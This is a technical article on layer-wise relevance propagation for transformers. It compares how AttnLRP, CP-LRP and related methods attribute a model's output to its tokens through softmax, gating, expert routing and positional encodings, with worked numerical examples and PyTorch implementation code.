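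Arras and colleagues point out that researchers had already used a similar equal split in recurrent networks. With an equal split, the scores for a product of three factors depend on which two the network multiplies first, as You and colleagues prove.

### The softmax rule and its constant term

For a single row of attention, write $s_k$ for the logits and $a_k$ for the weights. The derivatives of the softmax are

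$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_k} = a_j\,(\delta_{jk} - a_k).$$

AttnLRP replaces the softmax with a linear approximation around the actual logits:

$$a_j = \sum_k s_k\,a_j\,(\delta_{jk} - a_k) + b_j.$$

The constant $b_j$ is whatever the linear terms leave over. Logit $k$'s share of the relevance $R(a_j)$ is its linear term divided by $a_j$. The factor $a_j$ cancels, and adding up the shares from all the weights in the row gives

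$$R(s_k) = \sum_j s_k\,(\delta_{jk} - a_k)\,R(a_j) = s_k\Big(R(a_k) - a_k\sum_j R(a_j)\Big).$$

The bracket is the difference between the relevance of token $k$'s weight and the relevance it would have if the row's relevance were distributed in proportion to the attention weights. It is positive for tokens whose values support the explained score more than the row's average.

In the example, the attention weights have relevance 1.5 and 0.25, a total of 1.75. Token A's logit receives $\ln 3 \times (1.5 - 0.75 \times 1.75) = 0.206$. Token B's logit is zero, so it receives nothing. The constants absorb the remaining 1.544, which is 44 percent of the score of 3.5.

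Achtibat and colleagues justify the constant by considering what each operation returns for an input of zero. RMSNorm and matrix products return zero, so their rules assign no relevance to a constant. The softmax returns $1/N$ for each of $N$ tokens, as if it had a built-in bias. In the example, logits of zero would still give an output of 3, so most of the 3.5 would remain whatever the query and keys contained, and crediting all of it to the logits would overstate their effect.

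You et al. object to what they call structural bias. They argue that when the logits are uniform, the softmax shows only its default behaviour, and LRP spreads relevance evenly over inputs that may have had no effect. AttnLRP's softmax rule does not do this when the logits are zero, because it multiplies by the logit. The objection applies more directly to rules that divide the constant among the inputs.

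Arras and colleagues prove that the softmax rule is the same as gradient × input for that layer. They also note that it does not conserve relevance, although You and colleagues describe AttnLRP's rules as conserving it locally. Both can be right if the share assigned to the constant counts as relevance, but no token receives that share.

Adding the same number to every logit in a row leaves the softmax output unchanged but can change the relevance the rule assigns to each logit. Software often subtracts the largest logit before exponentiating to avoid overflow. In the example, this changes the logits to 0 and $-\ln 3$. The rule would then give 0 to token A and 0.206 to token B, the reverse of the earlier result. The query and key scores stay the same if the backward pass treats the subtracted number as a bias, so the problem affects only interpretations of the logits' own relevance scores.

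### Queries, keys and the total

An attention logit is again a sum of products, $s_{ij} = \sum_r q_{ir}k_{jr}/\sqrt{d}$, so the rule for matrix products applies a second time. For the query it is, with ε = 0,

$$R(q_{ir}) = \sum_j \frac{q_{ir}\,k_{jr}/\sqrt{d}}{2\,s_{ij}}\,R(s_{ij}).$$

The key's rule has the same terms, summed over query tokens. Since $R(s_{ij})$ contains the factor $s_{ij}$, the logit cancels:

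$$R(q_{ir}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{q_{ir}\,k_{jr}}{\sqrt{d}}\Big(R(a_{ij}) - a_{ij}\sum_m R(a_{im})\Big).$$

In the example, the query and token A's key each get a relevance score of 0.103. The learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are linear layers, so the ε-rule propagates the relevance scores back through them to the token vectors. Each token's relevance is then the sum of what it receives through its query, key and value.

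| Recipient | Gradient × input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of token A | 3.00 | 3.0 | 1.500 |
| Value of token B | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Query | 0.41 | 0 | 0.103 |
| Key of token A | 0.41 | 0 | 0.103 |
| Key of token B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed down | 4.32 | 3.5 | 1.956 |
| Absorbed by the softmax constants | – | 0 | 1.544 |

Arras and colleagues show that the equal split amounts to halving the gradient at each product. This gives a simple way to compare the totals. Ali and colleagues found that gradient × input passes down the output's relevance plus twice a covariance between logits and values. AttnLRP halves the values' part once and the part for queries and keys twice, so it passes down

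$$\sum R(v) + \sum R(q) + \sum R(k) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i R(o_i) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \text{Cov}_i(s,v)\cdot g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient that reaches $o_i$ under AttnLRP's rules. The covariance in the example is 0.412, and half of 3.912 is 1.956. If the covariance is zero, exactly half of the relevance disappears at the softmax. If it is negative, even less than half arrives below. With the two values swapped, for instance, the output is 2.5, the values receive 1.25, and the logit of token A receives −0.206.

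### Why earlier rules were unstable

Before LRP was applied to transformers, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) applied it to a recurrent translation model with attention in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*. They ignored nonlinear activation functions, citing the original LRP paper for the claim that the method does not depend on them, and gave no separate rule for the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues classify this treatment of the softmax as the identity rule, which gives each logit the relevance of its attention weight, and report that Chefer and colleagues also used it.

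The identity rule passes relevance through a function unchanged. This is reasonable for a function with one input and one output, like a ReLU, because no other input could receive the relevance. In a softmax, every output depends on every input, so *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* rejects the identity rule for it.

For element-wise products, Ding and colleagues divided relevance in proportion to the factors' values. If the product of a weight of 0.75 and a value of 4 had 3 units of relevance, the weight would get 0.47 and the value 2.53. This conserves relevance, but the division depends on the factors' scale. Doubling the value to 8 and halving the next layer's weights would leave every prediction unchanged, but the share for the weight of 0.75 would drop to 0.26.

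Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) gave the softmax an explicit rule in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. They wanted to measure how much of each prediction came from the source sentence and how much from the part of the translation already written. These proportions make sense only if the contributions add up to a whole. The rule therefore uses a Taylor expansion and divides its constant term evenly among the inputs.

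The alternatives give quite different results when applied to the 1.75 units that reach the attention weights in the example. The middle row uses the constant from AttnLRP's approximation.

| Rule for the softmax | Logit of token A ($\ln 3$) | Logit of token B (0) | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.500 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Constant spread evenly | 0.978 | 0.772 | 0 |
| Constant absorbs relevance | 0.206 | 0 | 1.544 |

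Both conserving rules assign relevance to a logit of zero. This causes a problem at the next step because the ε-rule divides by the logit. Suppose token B's logit is 0.001, the sum of the query-key terms 2.001 and −2. Under the identity rule, the logit has relevance 0.25. Its two terms then receive $2001 \times 0.25 = 500.25$ and $-2000 \times 0.25 = -500$, before each is split between query and key. These still add up to 0.25, so checking the total would not reveal the problem.

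AttnLRP gives the same logit a relevance of about −0.00019, because the rule multiplies by the logit. The two terms receive about −0.375 and 0.375. Dividing by the logit exactly cancels the multiplication, however small the logit is. A larger stabilizer would also limit the values the other rules produce, but by absorbing relevance, which those rules were meant to avoid.

Amplification compounds across layers, so just five amplifications by a factor of 1,000 would produce scores of $10^{15}$, as large as those in the Llama 2 example from the previous section. The two unstable treatments in that example were the identity rule and the evenly spread constant. Achtibat and colleagues combined each with AttnLRP's rules in every layer except the softmax, so the comparison isolates the softmax rule well but does not reproduce the older methods in full.

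The difference matters most for Voita and colleagues' method, which kept only positive contributions. They had tried weighting negative contributions equally, but the heatmaps did not look reasonable to them. With only positive terms in the denominator, no input can receive more than the relevance being divided, so terms of 2.001 and −2 cannot produce the very large values they did above. The method still doubles relevance in products if it applies the linear rule to both factors, as Achtibat and colleagues describe it. Achtibat and colleagues also report that the earlier variants were unstable in preliminary experiments, and they left those variants out of their benchmarks. However, the Llama 2 example explains only why an evenly spread constant fails when combined with the ε-rule.

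*Revisiting LRP* (2025) names conservation and numerical stability as the two principles behind LRP's rules. These principles conflict at the softmax. CP-LRP satisfies both by assigning no relevance to the logits, while AttnLRP maintains stability but not conservation, because the constant term absorbs relevance.

### When one token takes nearly all the attention

A softmax is saturated when one of its outputs is close to 1. Small changes in the logits then barely move the outputs, and the derivative $a_k(1 - a_k)$ is almost zero. If $a_k = 1$ and all the relevance sits on that weight, the rule gives

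$$R(s_k) = s_k\,\big(R(a_k) - 1 \cdot R(a_k)\big) = 0.$$

The constant has absorbed all the relevance. If this happened in a softmax at the end of a classifier, no relevance would reach the input, even when the model was almost certain of its answer. Achtibat and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by explaining the logit. To explain the probability, they suggest flattening the softmax output by raising the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. They did not test this, and it would explain a different probability from the one the model produced.

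The explanation survives inside attention because half of the relevance goes to the values before the rest reaches the softmax. If token A's logit in the two-token example increases from $\ln 3$ to 10, its attention weight becomes 0.99995 and the output is almost exactly 4. Token A's value and attention weight each receive relevance of about 2, while its logit receives 0.0005.

That last number is hard to defend as a measure of the logit's effect. If both logits were zero, the output would be 3, so the logit of 10 raised it by a full unit. The local derivative doesn't capture this increase because it occurs as the logit rises from 0 to perhaps 5.

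The argument from the constant is also weaker here. With two tokens, the softmax's default output would justify a constant of 0.5. But AttnLRP's constant comes from an approximation around the actual logits, so it also includes the approximation error. In the original example, the constants are 0.544 and 0.456, close to 0.5. In the saturated example, token A's constant is 0.9995. About half of that is the default output, and the rest is an effect of the logits that the linear terms do not capture.

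Saturation also limits what AttnLRP can add to CP-LRP. The reason to send relevance to queries and keys is that some heads select information, like the hypothetical head that finds "dog" because the question is about Ben's pet. If this head puts 99.99 percent of its attention on "dog", AttnLRP assigns almost no relevance to the query that determined the selection. "Ben" receives relevance through the query only when the head spreads its attention across several tokens.

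### What absorbed relevance costs

AttnLRP does not strictly conserve relevance at the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues count the relevance assigned to the constant term as preserved, as they do for biases. This accounting is consistent, but a linear layer's bias is a fixed parameter, while the softmax constant changes with every input and includes an error term.

Ranking tokens doesn't require the relevance scores to add up to the logit, but claiming that the source sentence supplied 60 percent of a prediction does. Voita and colleagues' study therefore needed a rule that preserved the total.

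The loss can also change rankings, because it is uneven. AttnLRP gives the values half of the relevance in each attention layer, so a route through the values of three layers carries an eighth of what CP-LRP would give it, if all other rules are the same. A route along the residual connections loses nothing in attention. When a model predicts the next token, the last token of the prompt can reach the output through the residual connections alone, while earlier tokens need at least one attention step. AttnLRP therefore favours the last token more than CP-LRP does, unless the relevance from queries and keys makes up the difference.

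Part of the loss comes from combining two reference points. The equal split treats an attention weight of zero as the starting point and credits the weights with half of the output. The softmax rule then discards most of that half, because the weights would have been well above zero anyway. If the starting point were equal attention to both tokens, with the values at zero, a Shapley calculation for the two-token example would divide the total of 3.5 into 0.25 for the attention weights as a group and 3.25 for the values. The 0.25 is close to the 0.206 that AttnLRP sends to the logits, so most of the absorbed relevance would go to the values.

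Achtibat and colleagues support their rules mainly with experimental results. They started from CP-LRP and replaced only the rules for attention. On Mixtral, the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token belonged to the answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, and scores also improved on Llama 2 and Flan-T5. This comparison is better evidence for the attention rules than the comparison of complete methods, where changes in other layers contribute to the gap. But it tests the equal split and the softmax rule together against frozen attention weights, so it cannot show that letting the constant absorb relevance is better than returning it to the values.

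## Covering the rest of the model: feed-forward layers, expert routing, positions and image patches

A full backward pass also goes through residual connections, feed-forward networks and, depending on the model, expert routers, positional encodings and the layer that turns pixels into tokens. Most of these need no new mathematics. Software libraries bundle operations into modules such as attention or layer normalization, and people can always invent new kinds of module. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) therefore argues for writing LRP rules for the underlying tensor operations, which recur across architectures. Nishankar and colleagues reduce the attention and downsampling layers of vision transformers to four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two computed quantities, normalization or gating, and rearrangements such as splitting a vector into heads. Rearrangements move numbers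 without combining them, so LRP passes each number's relevance back to the position it came from.

### Residual connections and activation functions

A residual connection adds a sublayer's output to its input. This is a linear operation with weights of one, so the ε-rule divides each component's relevance between the two terms in proportion to their values. If the input contributes 3 and the sublayer adds 1, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the relevance. If the sublayer adds −2 instead, the sum is 1 and the shares are 3 and −2 times the incoming relevance. The shares still add up to the incoming relevance, but terms that nearly cancel produce large scores of opposite sign.

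An activation function has one input and one output, so Achtibat and colleagues pass its relevance down unchanged. Plain gradients do the same for a ReLU but not for smooth functions. SiLU, for example, is $x\,\sigma(x)$ with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and gradient × input multiplies the relevance by

$$1 + x\,(1 - \sigma(x)).$$

For $x = 1$ this factor is 1.27. For $x = -2$ it is −0.76, so the relevance changes sign. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) corrects this by holding $\sigma(x)$ constant in the backward pass. The function then acts as multiplication by a fixed number, so gradient × input returns exactly the relevance it received.

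In practice the correction hardly matters. When Mehri and colleagues removed it from an otherwise corrected backward pass through EVA2-S, a vision transformer, their deletion score fell only from 71.7 to 71.6. (A higher score means that removing the top-ranked patches first reduces accuracy more.) They explain the small difference by noting that activations are often in saturated regions. At $x = 6$, for instance, SiLU is almost a straight line and the factor is only 1.015.

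Passing relevance through unchanged is safe only if the function returns zero for an input of zero. A sigmoid returns 0.5, so the rule could assign relevance to an input of zero. The same problem made the rule unstable for the softmax. Nishankar and colleagues treat sigmoid gates as constants instead.

### Gated feed-forward networks

SwiGLU multiplies two branches, $\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)$ and $W_{\text{up}}\,x$, component by component. Both depend on the input, so AttnLRP applies its rule for products and gives each branch half of the relevance. Ali and colleagues did not discuss such layers, but Achtibat and colleagues extend CP-LRP to them by holding the SiLU branch constant and sending all the relevance through the other branch.

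If a single hidden unit's gate branch is 1 before the SiLU and its other branch is 4, the score is SiLU(1) × 4 = 0.731 × 4 = 2.92.

| Recipient | Gradient × input | CP-LRP, extended | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate branch, before SiLU | 3.71 | 0 | 1.46 |
| Other branch | 2.92 | 2.92 | 1.46 |
| Sum | 6.63 | 2.92 | 2.92 |

Mehri and colleagues also use an equal split, by halving the gradient of each branch. Undoing the halving on EVA2-S lowered the deletion score from 71.7 to 67.0, a much larger effect than that of the activation function. Errors in products also compound over layers. On the same model, the sum of the CP-LRP scores differed from the output it should equal by 1,233 on average, compared with 2.2 for AttnLRP. Missing gate rules are a likely cause, although uncounted biases may account for part of the error.

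The reason the split changes which tokens score highest is less obvious. A feed-forward network processes each token separately, and both branches take the same token vector as input, so in a model without biases the token gets the same total relevance back whether the gate receives half or nothing. But when Achtibat and colleagues switched Llama 2 from the constant gate to the equal split, faithfulness on Wikipedia text rose from 9.49 to 10.93. They measure faithfulness as the area between two perturbation curves, one removing the least relevant tokens first and the other the most relevant. The gain must come from how the relevance is spread over the vector's components, because that spread determines how earlier layers divide it between the residual connection and attention.

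### Shared keys and expert routing

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share the same keys and values. The forward pass in effect copies the keys and values, and the backward pass adds up the relevance of the copies. In OPEN-1B, each value head collects relevance from four query heads. Nishankar and colleagues consider this case covered without a separate test because copying needs no rule of its own. If a model also normalizes its queries and keys, the backward pass treats the normalization scale as constant there too.

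Mixture-of-experts models replace the feed-forward network with many parallel networks, the experts, and use only a few for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) sets out the usual design. A router scores all the experts, the layer selects the top few, and the scores determine routing weights $g_i$, for instance through a softmax. The output is

$$y = \sum_i g_i\,E_i(x),$$

with $g_i = 0$ for experts that the router did not select.

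The combined expert output has the same form as an attention output, with experts in place of tokens, so we can reuse the numbers from the two-token example. If the router's scores for two selected experts are $\ln 3$ and 0, and the experts return 4 and 2, the output is 3.5. AttnLRP assigns relevance of 1.5 and 0.25 to the expert outputs and 0.206 to the first router score. The softmax constants absorb the remaining 1.544. Extended CP-LRP assigns 3 and 0.5 to the expert outputs and no relevance to the router.

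Neither method assigns relevance to the selection itself. A slightly different token vector might have reached another expert, but the backward pass covers only the experts that ran and their weights. Mixtral applies the softmax after selection, so the rejected experts' scores receive no relevance. If a model instead applies the softmax to all experts before selection, a rejected expert's score can still receive some, because it lowers the weights of the selected experts. If a layer selects a single expert and then applies the softmax, the weight is always 1. AttnLRP would then assign half of the relevance to this fixed weight, and the softmax constant would absorb all of that half. Holding the weight constant is clearly better in that case.

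For their Mixtral test, Achtibat and colleagues took questions from SQuAD v2, where the answer appears in a given passage, and replaced CP-LRP's rules one layer type at a time. They also measured how well the positively scored tokens overlapped with the answer.

| Rules in use | Top token in answer | Overlap with answer |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 50% | 0.40 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 70% | 0.53 |
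| … and in gated feed-forward layers | 78% | 0.57 |
| … and in expert routing | 96% | 0.72 |

Attention accounts for 20 of the 46 points and routing for 18, although a different order of replacement might give different figures. The size of the routing gain is surprising because a router works within a single token and its rule cannot move relevance directly from one token to another. Absorption may explain part of the gain, since the softmax constants take relevance away from the expert layers but not from the residual connections around them, which changes the balance between the two. The router also sends relevance to different components of the token vector than the experts do, and the ablation cannot separate this effect from absorption.

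### Positions as inputs

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need to encode position. Older models add a position vector to each token's embedding. Most current language models use rotary encodings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so that their dot product depends on the distance between tokens. Earlier LRP methods treated both kinds of encoding as fixed parts of the model. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues treat them as inputs with their own relevance and call the resulting method positional-aware LRP. They pair each token embedding $E_i$ with positional terms $P_{i,k}$, one for every layer $k$ that uses positions.

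For an added position vector, $z_i = E_i + P_i$, and the ε-rule divides the relevance component by component:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{E_i + P_i + \varepsilon}\,R(z_i).$$

If a component of the embedding is 3, the position adds 1 and their sum has relevance 8, then the embedding gets 6 and the position gets 2. Scores that cover only the embedding lose those 2 units. In DeiT, a family of vision transformers, the positional share was 17 percent of all relevance in the Tiny model, 22 percent in Small and 9 percent in Base. A simpler way to keep this share is to stop the backward pass at the sum, $z_i$, which gives each token the full 8.

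The rule for rotary encodings changes more. A rotation by a fixed matrix is a linear map, so ordinary LRP returns all the relevance of the rotated query $\tilde{q}_i$ to the unrotated one. Positional-aware LRP counts the rotation matrix as a second input and applies AttnLRP's equal split. In each layer the position receives

$$R(P_{i,k}) = \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde{q}_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde{k}_i).$$

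The other half continues through the query and key to earlier layers. By layer 20, the vector at position $i$ also holds information from other tokens. Ordinary propagation would trace the relevance back to those tokens, but this method keeps half of it at position $i$.

Conservation now means that token relevance and positional relevance, added over all layers, equal the output score:

$$f(x) = \sum_i R(E_i) + \sum_i \sum_k R(P_{i,k}).$$

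The proof assumes that the rest of the backward pass conserves relevance. AttnLRP meets this assumption only if the total includes the relevance absorbed by the softmax constants. With CP-LRP, the rotary terms would all be zero because no relevance reaches the queries and keys.

The equal split is hard to interpret here. It assumes a baseline of zero, but an all-zero matrix doesn't correspond to any position. If positions start from zero, the first token's rotation matrix is the identity, which leaves the query and key unchanged, yet the rule still assigns half of the query's and key's relevance to that matrix.

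Bakish and colleagues also use a small example to prove that existing rules are unfaithful, but their calculation leaves out the softmax. The example model has one head, and its positional encoding adds a distance term to the attention logits. The queries and keys are zero and every value equals the same constant, so existing rules give each token a score of zero. With the softmax included, the attention weights sum to 1 and the output equals that constant wherever the tokens are, so position has no effect to explain.

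### Results for positional relevance

The experiments give better support than the proof does. Bakish and colleagues tested LLaMA 3 8B, without fine-tuning, on multiple-choice questions and next-word prediction. The table shows results for building up a text from its highest-scoring tokens. Higher activation area and lower error area are better.

| Scores | Questions: activation | Questions: error | Next word: activation | Next word: error |
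|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.365 | 66.4 | 0.559 | 41.7 |
| Positions only | 0.374 | 61.0 | 0.557 | 40.5 |
| Tokens and positions | 0.377 | 61.3 | 0.562 | 40.5 |

A second test, which prunes the lowest-scoring tokens first, showed the same pattern. The improvements are modest, especially for next-word prediction. On a small model, Tiny-LLaMA, positional relevance alone cut the error area from 8.07 to 3.92, while the combination cut it to 4.92.

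The positional score is half the relevance of the rotated queries and keys, and those vectors carry the content of the text as well as its order. The positions-only variant is therefore closer to a map of how much relevance reached each token's queries and keys, added up over all layers. This signal is useful, but it does not isolate the effect of position, so we can't conclude from it that word order matters more than the words.

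In tests of DeiT on ImageNet that removed the least relevant patches first, the combined scores did better, raising the area under the accuracy curve by 2.8 points for Base and Small and 6.3 points for Tiny. When the tests removed the most relevant patches first, AttnLRP did better in three of six comparisons. The combined scores also improved overlap with the objects' outlines by 1 to 3 points.

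The last step of the method complicates all of these comparisons. Before adding up a token's scores, it discards every negative component:

$$R_i = \sum_d R(E_i)_d^{+} + \sum_k \sum_d R(P_{i,k})_d^{+}.$$

Suppose one token has components of 5 and −4, and another has 2 and 1. Their signed totals are 1 and 3, but summing only the positive components gives 5 and 3, which reverses the ranking. Without the negative components, no token can count as evidence against the prediction, and the scores generally add up to more than the logit. The conservation proof applies to the relevance before this step, not to the heatmap the user sees.

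The step also seems to account for much of the improvement. On movie reviews with LLaMA 2, removing the separate positive sums for each layer lowered the activation area from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Without those sums, the method was worse than AttnLRP on three of four measures. The published tables do not include AttnLRP with the same positive-only sum, which would be a useful control.

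### Why image patches need another rule

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each into a token with a linear layer, usually implemented as a convolution. Some architectures later merge neighbouring patches by concatenating their vectors and applying another linear layer. The ε-rule applies to both layers, but the resulting maps are noisy.

Achtibat and colleagues saw strong noise in vision transformers but none in language models, and they suspect this is because text is discrete. They attribute the noise to gradient shattering, in which gradients in deep networks can change erratically between nearly identical inputs. The ε-rule has the same weakness because it is equivalent to gradient × input in linear layers.

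Opposing contributions make the noise worse, because a small output can pass down large positive and negative shares. The γ-rule dampens them. For a positive output $z_j$ with contributions $z_{ij}$, it strengthens the positive contributions by a factor of $1 + \gamma$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}\,R_j.$$

For a negative output, it strengthens the negative contributions instead. The table divides one unit of relevance between contributions of 6 and −5.

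| Rule | Share of 6 | Share of −5 |
|---|---|---|
| ε-rule (γ = 0) | 6 | −5 |
| γ = 0.25 | 3 | −2 |
| γ = 1 | 1.71 | −0.71 |
| γ → ∞ | 1 | 0 |

Every row sums to 1, so conservation cannot determine the right γ. A small γ leaves noise in the map, while a large one removes real evidence against the class.

Nishankar and colleagues print a version that strengthens positive weights instead of positive contributions. The two versions agree only if the output is positive and none of the layer's inputs is negative. When the output is negative, the weight-based version still strengthens the positive weights, which can make the shares larger. With positive inputs and γ = 0.25, it gives contributions of 5 and −6 shares of 25 and −24, whereas the contribution-based rule gives −2 and 3. Negative inputs, which are common in transformers, cause problems even when the output is positive. Suppose an input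 of 2 and a weight of 3 contribute 6, while an input of −1 and a weight of 5 contribute −5. Both weights are positive, so both contributions grow by the same factor, the shares stay at 6 and −5, and the weight-based rule doesn't reduce the noise.

### Tuning γ and skipping the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues searched over rules for each layer type and chose γ = 0.25 for convolutions, γ = 0.05 for most linear layers and the ε-rule for the linear layers inside attention. They warn that other models may need different values. Nishankar and colleagues use almost the reverse, with 0.25 for linear layers and a value they had to lower to 0.05 for the deep convolutional layers of one model family. Achtibat and colleagues also used perturbation tests in their search, and later ranked the methods with the same kind of test, so a fair comparison has to tune the competing methods as well.

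The choice of γ matters far more than the treatment of the softmax. On the large vision transformer ViT-L-16, adding the γ-rule to CP-LRP raised faithfulness from 4.96 to 6.97, and AttnLRP with the same γ values reached 7.17. On ViT-L-32, which uses larger patches, the corresponding scores were 4.07, 5.99 and 6.06. A variant of the γ-rule can also reduce noise in the softmax, but it takes more compute. For standard vision transformers, holding the attention weights constant and focusing on the choice of γ therefore takes less compute.

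In an ablation by Nishankar and colleagues, holding attention weights constant also preserved more of the relevance, 82 percent compared with 29 percent for AttnLRP's softmax rule. However, the softmax rule located objects better on the ViT-B model, so a user who only wants to find the object may still prefer it.

Mehri and colleagues instead attribute poor gradient maps in vision transformers to the systematic errors in products and normalization. They correct these errors by freezing attention weights and normalization scales and by fixing activations and gates as described above, without using a γ-rule. Across seven vision models, these corrections raised the average deletion score of gradient × input from 30.7 to 45.1, about the same as AttnLRP (44.9) and above CP-LRP (39.8). CP-LRP still did better on two of the seven models.

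The corrections also interact. On EVA2-S, undoing only the normalization correction lowered the score from 71.7 to 49.9, but undoing the attention correction as well raised it to 61.2. Testing one rule at a time can therefore be misleading about how much each contributes.

Their best method, with an average of 64.2, sums the corrected gradient × input maps from every layer, plus the relevance of the biases. Combining layers probably averages out some of the noise in a single map at the input. But each layer's map accounts for the full output, apart from biases, so the sum counts the output many times and the patch scores no longer add up to the logit.

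## Implementing the backward pass and checking that it is right

CP-LRP and AttnLRP take very little code to implement. PyTorch already computes a gradient for every operation in a model, and changing a few of those gradients turns gradient × input into either method. One ordinary backward pass then gives the relevance of every token. Arras and colleagues proved this for the full set of rules. Achtibat and colleagues released the LXT library with AttnLRP and have since rebuilt it around the same idea.

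### Choosing the score

The backward pass starts from one number. If the aim is to explain the difference between two logits, the pass starts from that difference. Every rule is linear in the relevance it receives, so the scores for the difference equal the scores for the first logit minus those for the second.

Checking the sign of a single logit before explaining it can help avoid misreading the heatmap. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the softmax unchanged, so training does not fix their overall level, and GPT-2's logits are mostly negative. For example, the chosen token might have a logit of −30 when the average is −90. The relevance must then sum to about −30, and words that favoured the token can appear as evidence against it. According to LXT's *Quickstart*, this can flip the signs of a heatmap, especially for short prompts.

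That guide's remedy is to start the backward pass with 1 for the chosen token and −1/N for every other token in a vocabulary of N. This explains roughly the chosen logit minus the average logit, which is +60 in the example. The result roughly matches an explanation of the softmax output only when all tokens are equally likely, because the softmax gradient weights each competitor by its probability, though the guide calls the two equivalent. The difference between the chosen token's logit and that of one named alternative is easier to interpret.

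Explaining a wrong prediction can also be useful. LXT's developers gave a BERT grammar classifier a sentence containing "they has lots of parameters", and the model labeled it acceptable. The word "has" received negative relevance for the "acceptable" logit, which suggests that the error counted against that label but was outweighed.

### Making gradients return relevance

PyTorch's `detach` function returns the same numbers but stops gradients from passing through them. If $[z]_c$ stands for a detached copy of $z$, the changes for normalization, activation functions and CP-LRP's attention are

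$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{[s]_c}, \qquad y = x\left[\frac{g(x)}{x}\right]_c, \qquad o_i = \sum_j [a_{ij}]_c\, v_j.$$

Each new expression has the same value as the one it replaces, so the predictions stay the same. The previous section repaired SiLU by holding $\sigma(x)$ constant, and the activation formula extends that repair to other functions. The formula divides by $x$, so it fails at $x = 0$, but for SiLU the code can avoid the division by computing $\sigma(x)$ directly.

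AttnLRP gives each factor of a product half of the relevance. To get this from a gradient, replace $z = ab$ with

$$\hat{z} = \tfrac{1}{2}ab + \left[\tfrac{1}{2}ab\right]_c.$$

The value is still $ab$, but the derivative with respect to $a$ is now $b/2$. The relevance of $a$ is therefore

$$R(a) = a \cdot \frac{b}{2} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat{z}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\hat{z}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat{z}} = \frac{1}{2}R(\hat{z}),$$

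and the same holds for $b$. In a matrix product, each output is a sum of such terms. Sums need no change, so halving the gradient of the output applies the rule to all the terms at once.

The softmax needs no change either. With $R(a_j) = a_j\,\partial f/\partial a_j$, the chain rule gives

$$s_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_k} = s_k\sum_j a_j(\delta_{jk} - a_k)\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = s_k\Big(R(a_k) - a_k\sum_j R(a_j)\Big).$$

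The right-hand side is AttnLRP's softmax rule, so PyTorch's own gradient already implements it.

In simplified Python, the modified parts of a Llama-style block look like this:

```python
def half(z):                          # same value, half the gradient
    return 0.5 * z + (0.5 * z).detach()

def rms_norm(x):
    scale = sqrt(mean(x**2) + eps)
    return gain * x / scale.detach()

def attention(q, k, v):               # AttnLRP
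    s = half(q @ k.T / sqrt(d))
    a = softmax(s + mask)
    return half(a @ v)                # CP-LRP: a.detach() @ v

def feed_forward(x):
    g = W_gate(x)
    g = g * sigmoid(g).detach()       # SiLU
    return W_down(half(g * W_up(x)))  # CP-LRP: g.detach() * W_up(x)
```

Linear layers, residual connections and rotary position encodings keep their ordinary gradients.

The rules that reduce noise in vision models also fit this scheme, as Arras and colleagues show for a rule that counts only positive contributions. If $z^+$ is the sum of a layer's positive terms, the code computes $z^+\,[z/z^+]_c$. For a positive output, replacing $z^+$ with $z + \gamma z^+$ gives the γ-rule.

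### Running the pass

Token numbers are integers, so they have no gradient. The pass therefore ends at the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token:

```python
for p in model.parameters():
    p.requires_grad = False

E = embed(tokens).detach().requires_grad_()
logits = model(E)[last_position]
score = logits[token_a] - logits[token_b]
score.backward()
relevance = (E * E.grad).float().sum(-1)   # one number per token
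```

Multiplying the activations of any other layer by their gradients gives the relevance at that layer in the same way.

Turning off the parameters' gradients saves 14 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision. The final conversion to 32 bits matters because the sum runs over thousands of positive and negative components. Arras and colleagues found that precision had almost no effect on their accuracy results, but a test of whether the scores add up to the logit needs at least 32 bits throughout.

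Plotting code usually divides the scores by the largest absolute value, so they lie between −1 and 1. Any check on the total has to come before that step.

Vision transformers also need the γ-rule, which LXT takes from Zennit, an older LRP library. The LXT guide combines three values of γ for convolutions with five for linear layers, and the user chooses among the 15 resulting heatmaps by eye. Choosing by eye favours maps that look right over maps that are faithful to the model, so a perturbation test on held-out images would be better.

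### LXT and LRPx

The first version of LXT passed relevance backward instead of gradients, replacing PyTorch's backward function for each operation with an explicit LRP rule. It needed a special function even for residual addition, because the backward pass of an ordinary addition copies the incoming value to both inputs. This is correct for gradients but doubles the total relevance. In a 16-block model with two residual connections per block, using ordinary addition for all of them would multiply the total by $2^{32}$, about 4 billion.

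Arras and colleagues released LRPx, a small toolbox that uses the modified gradients instead. They timed AttnLRP in LRPx and LXT on the first 1,000 sentences of their dataset, using two types of GPU. LRPx's median speedup over LXT was 1.83x to 1.98x on BERT-base and 1.54x to 1.61x on Llama-3.2-1B.

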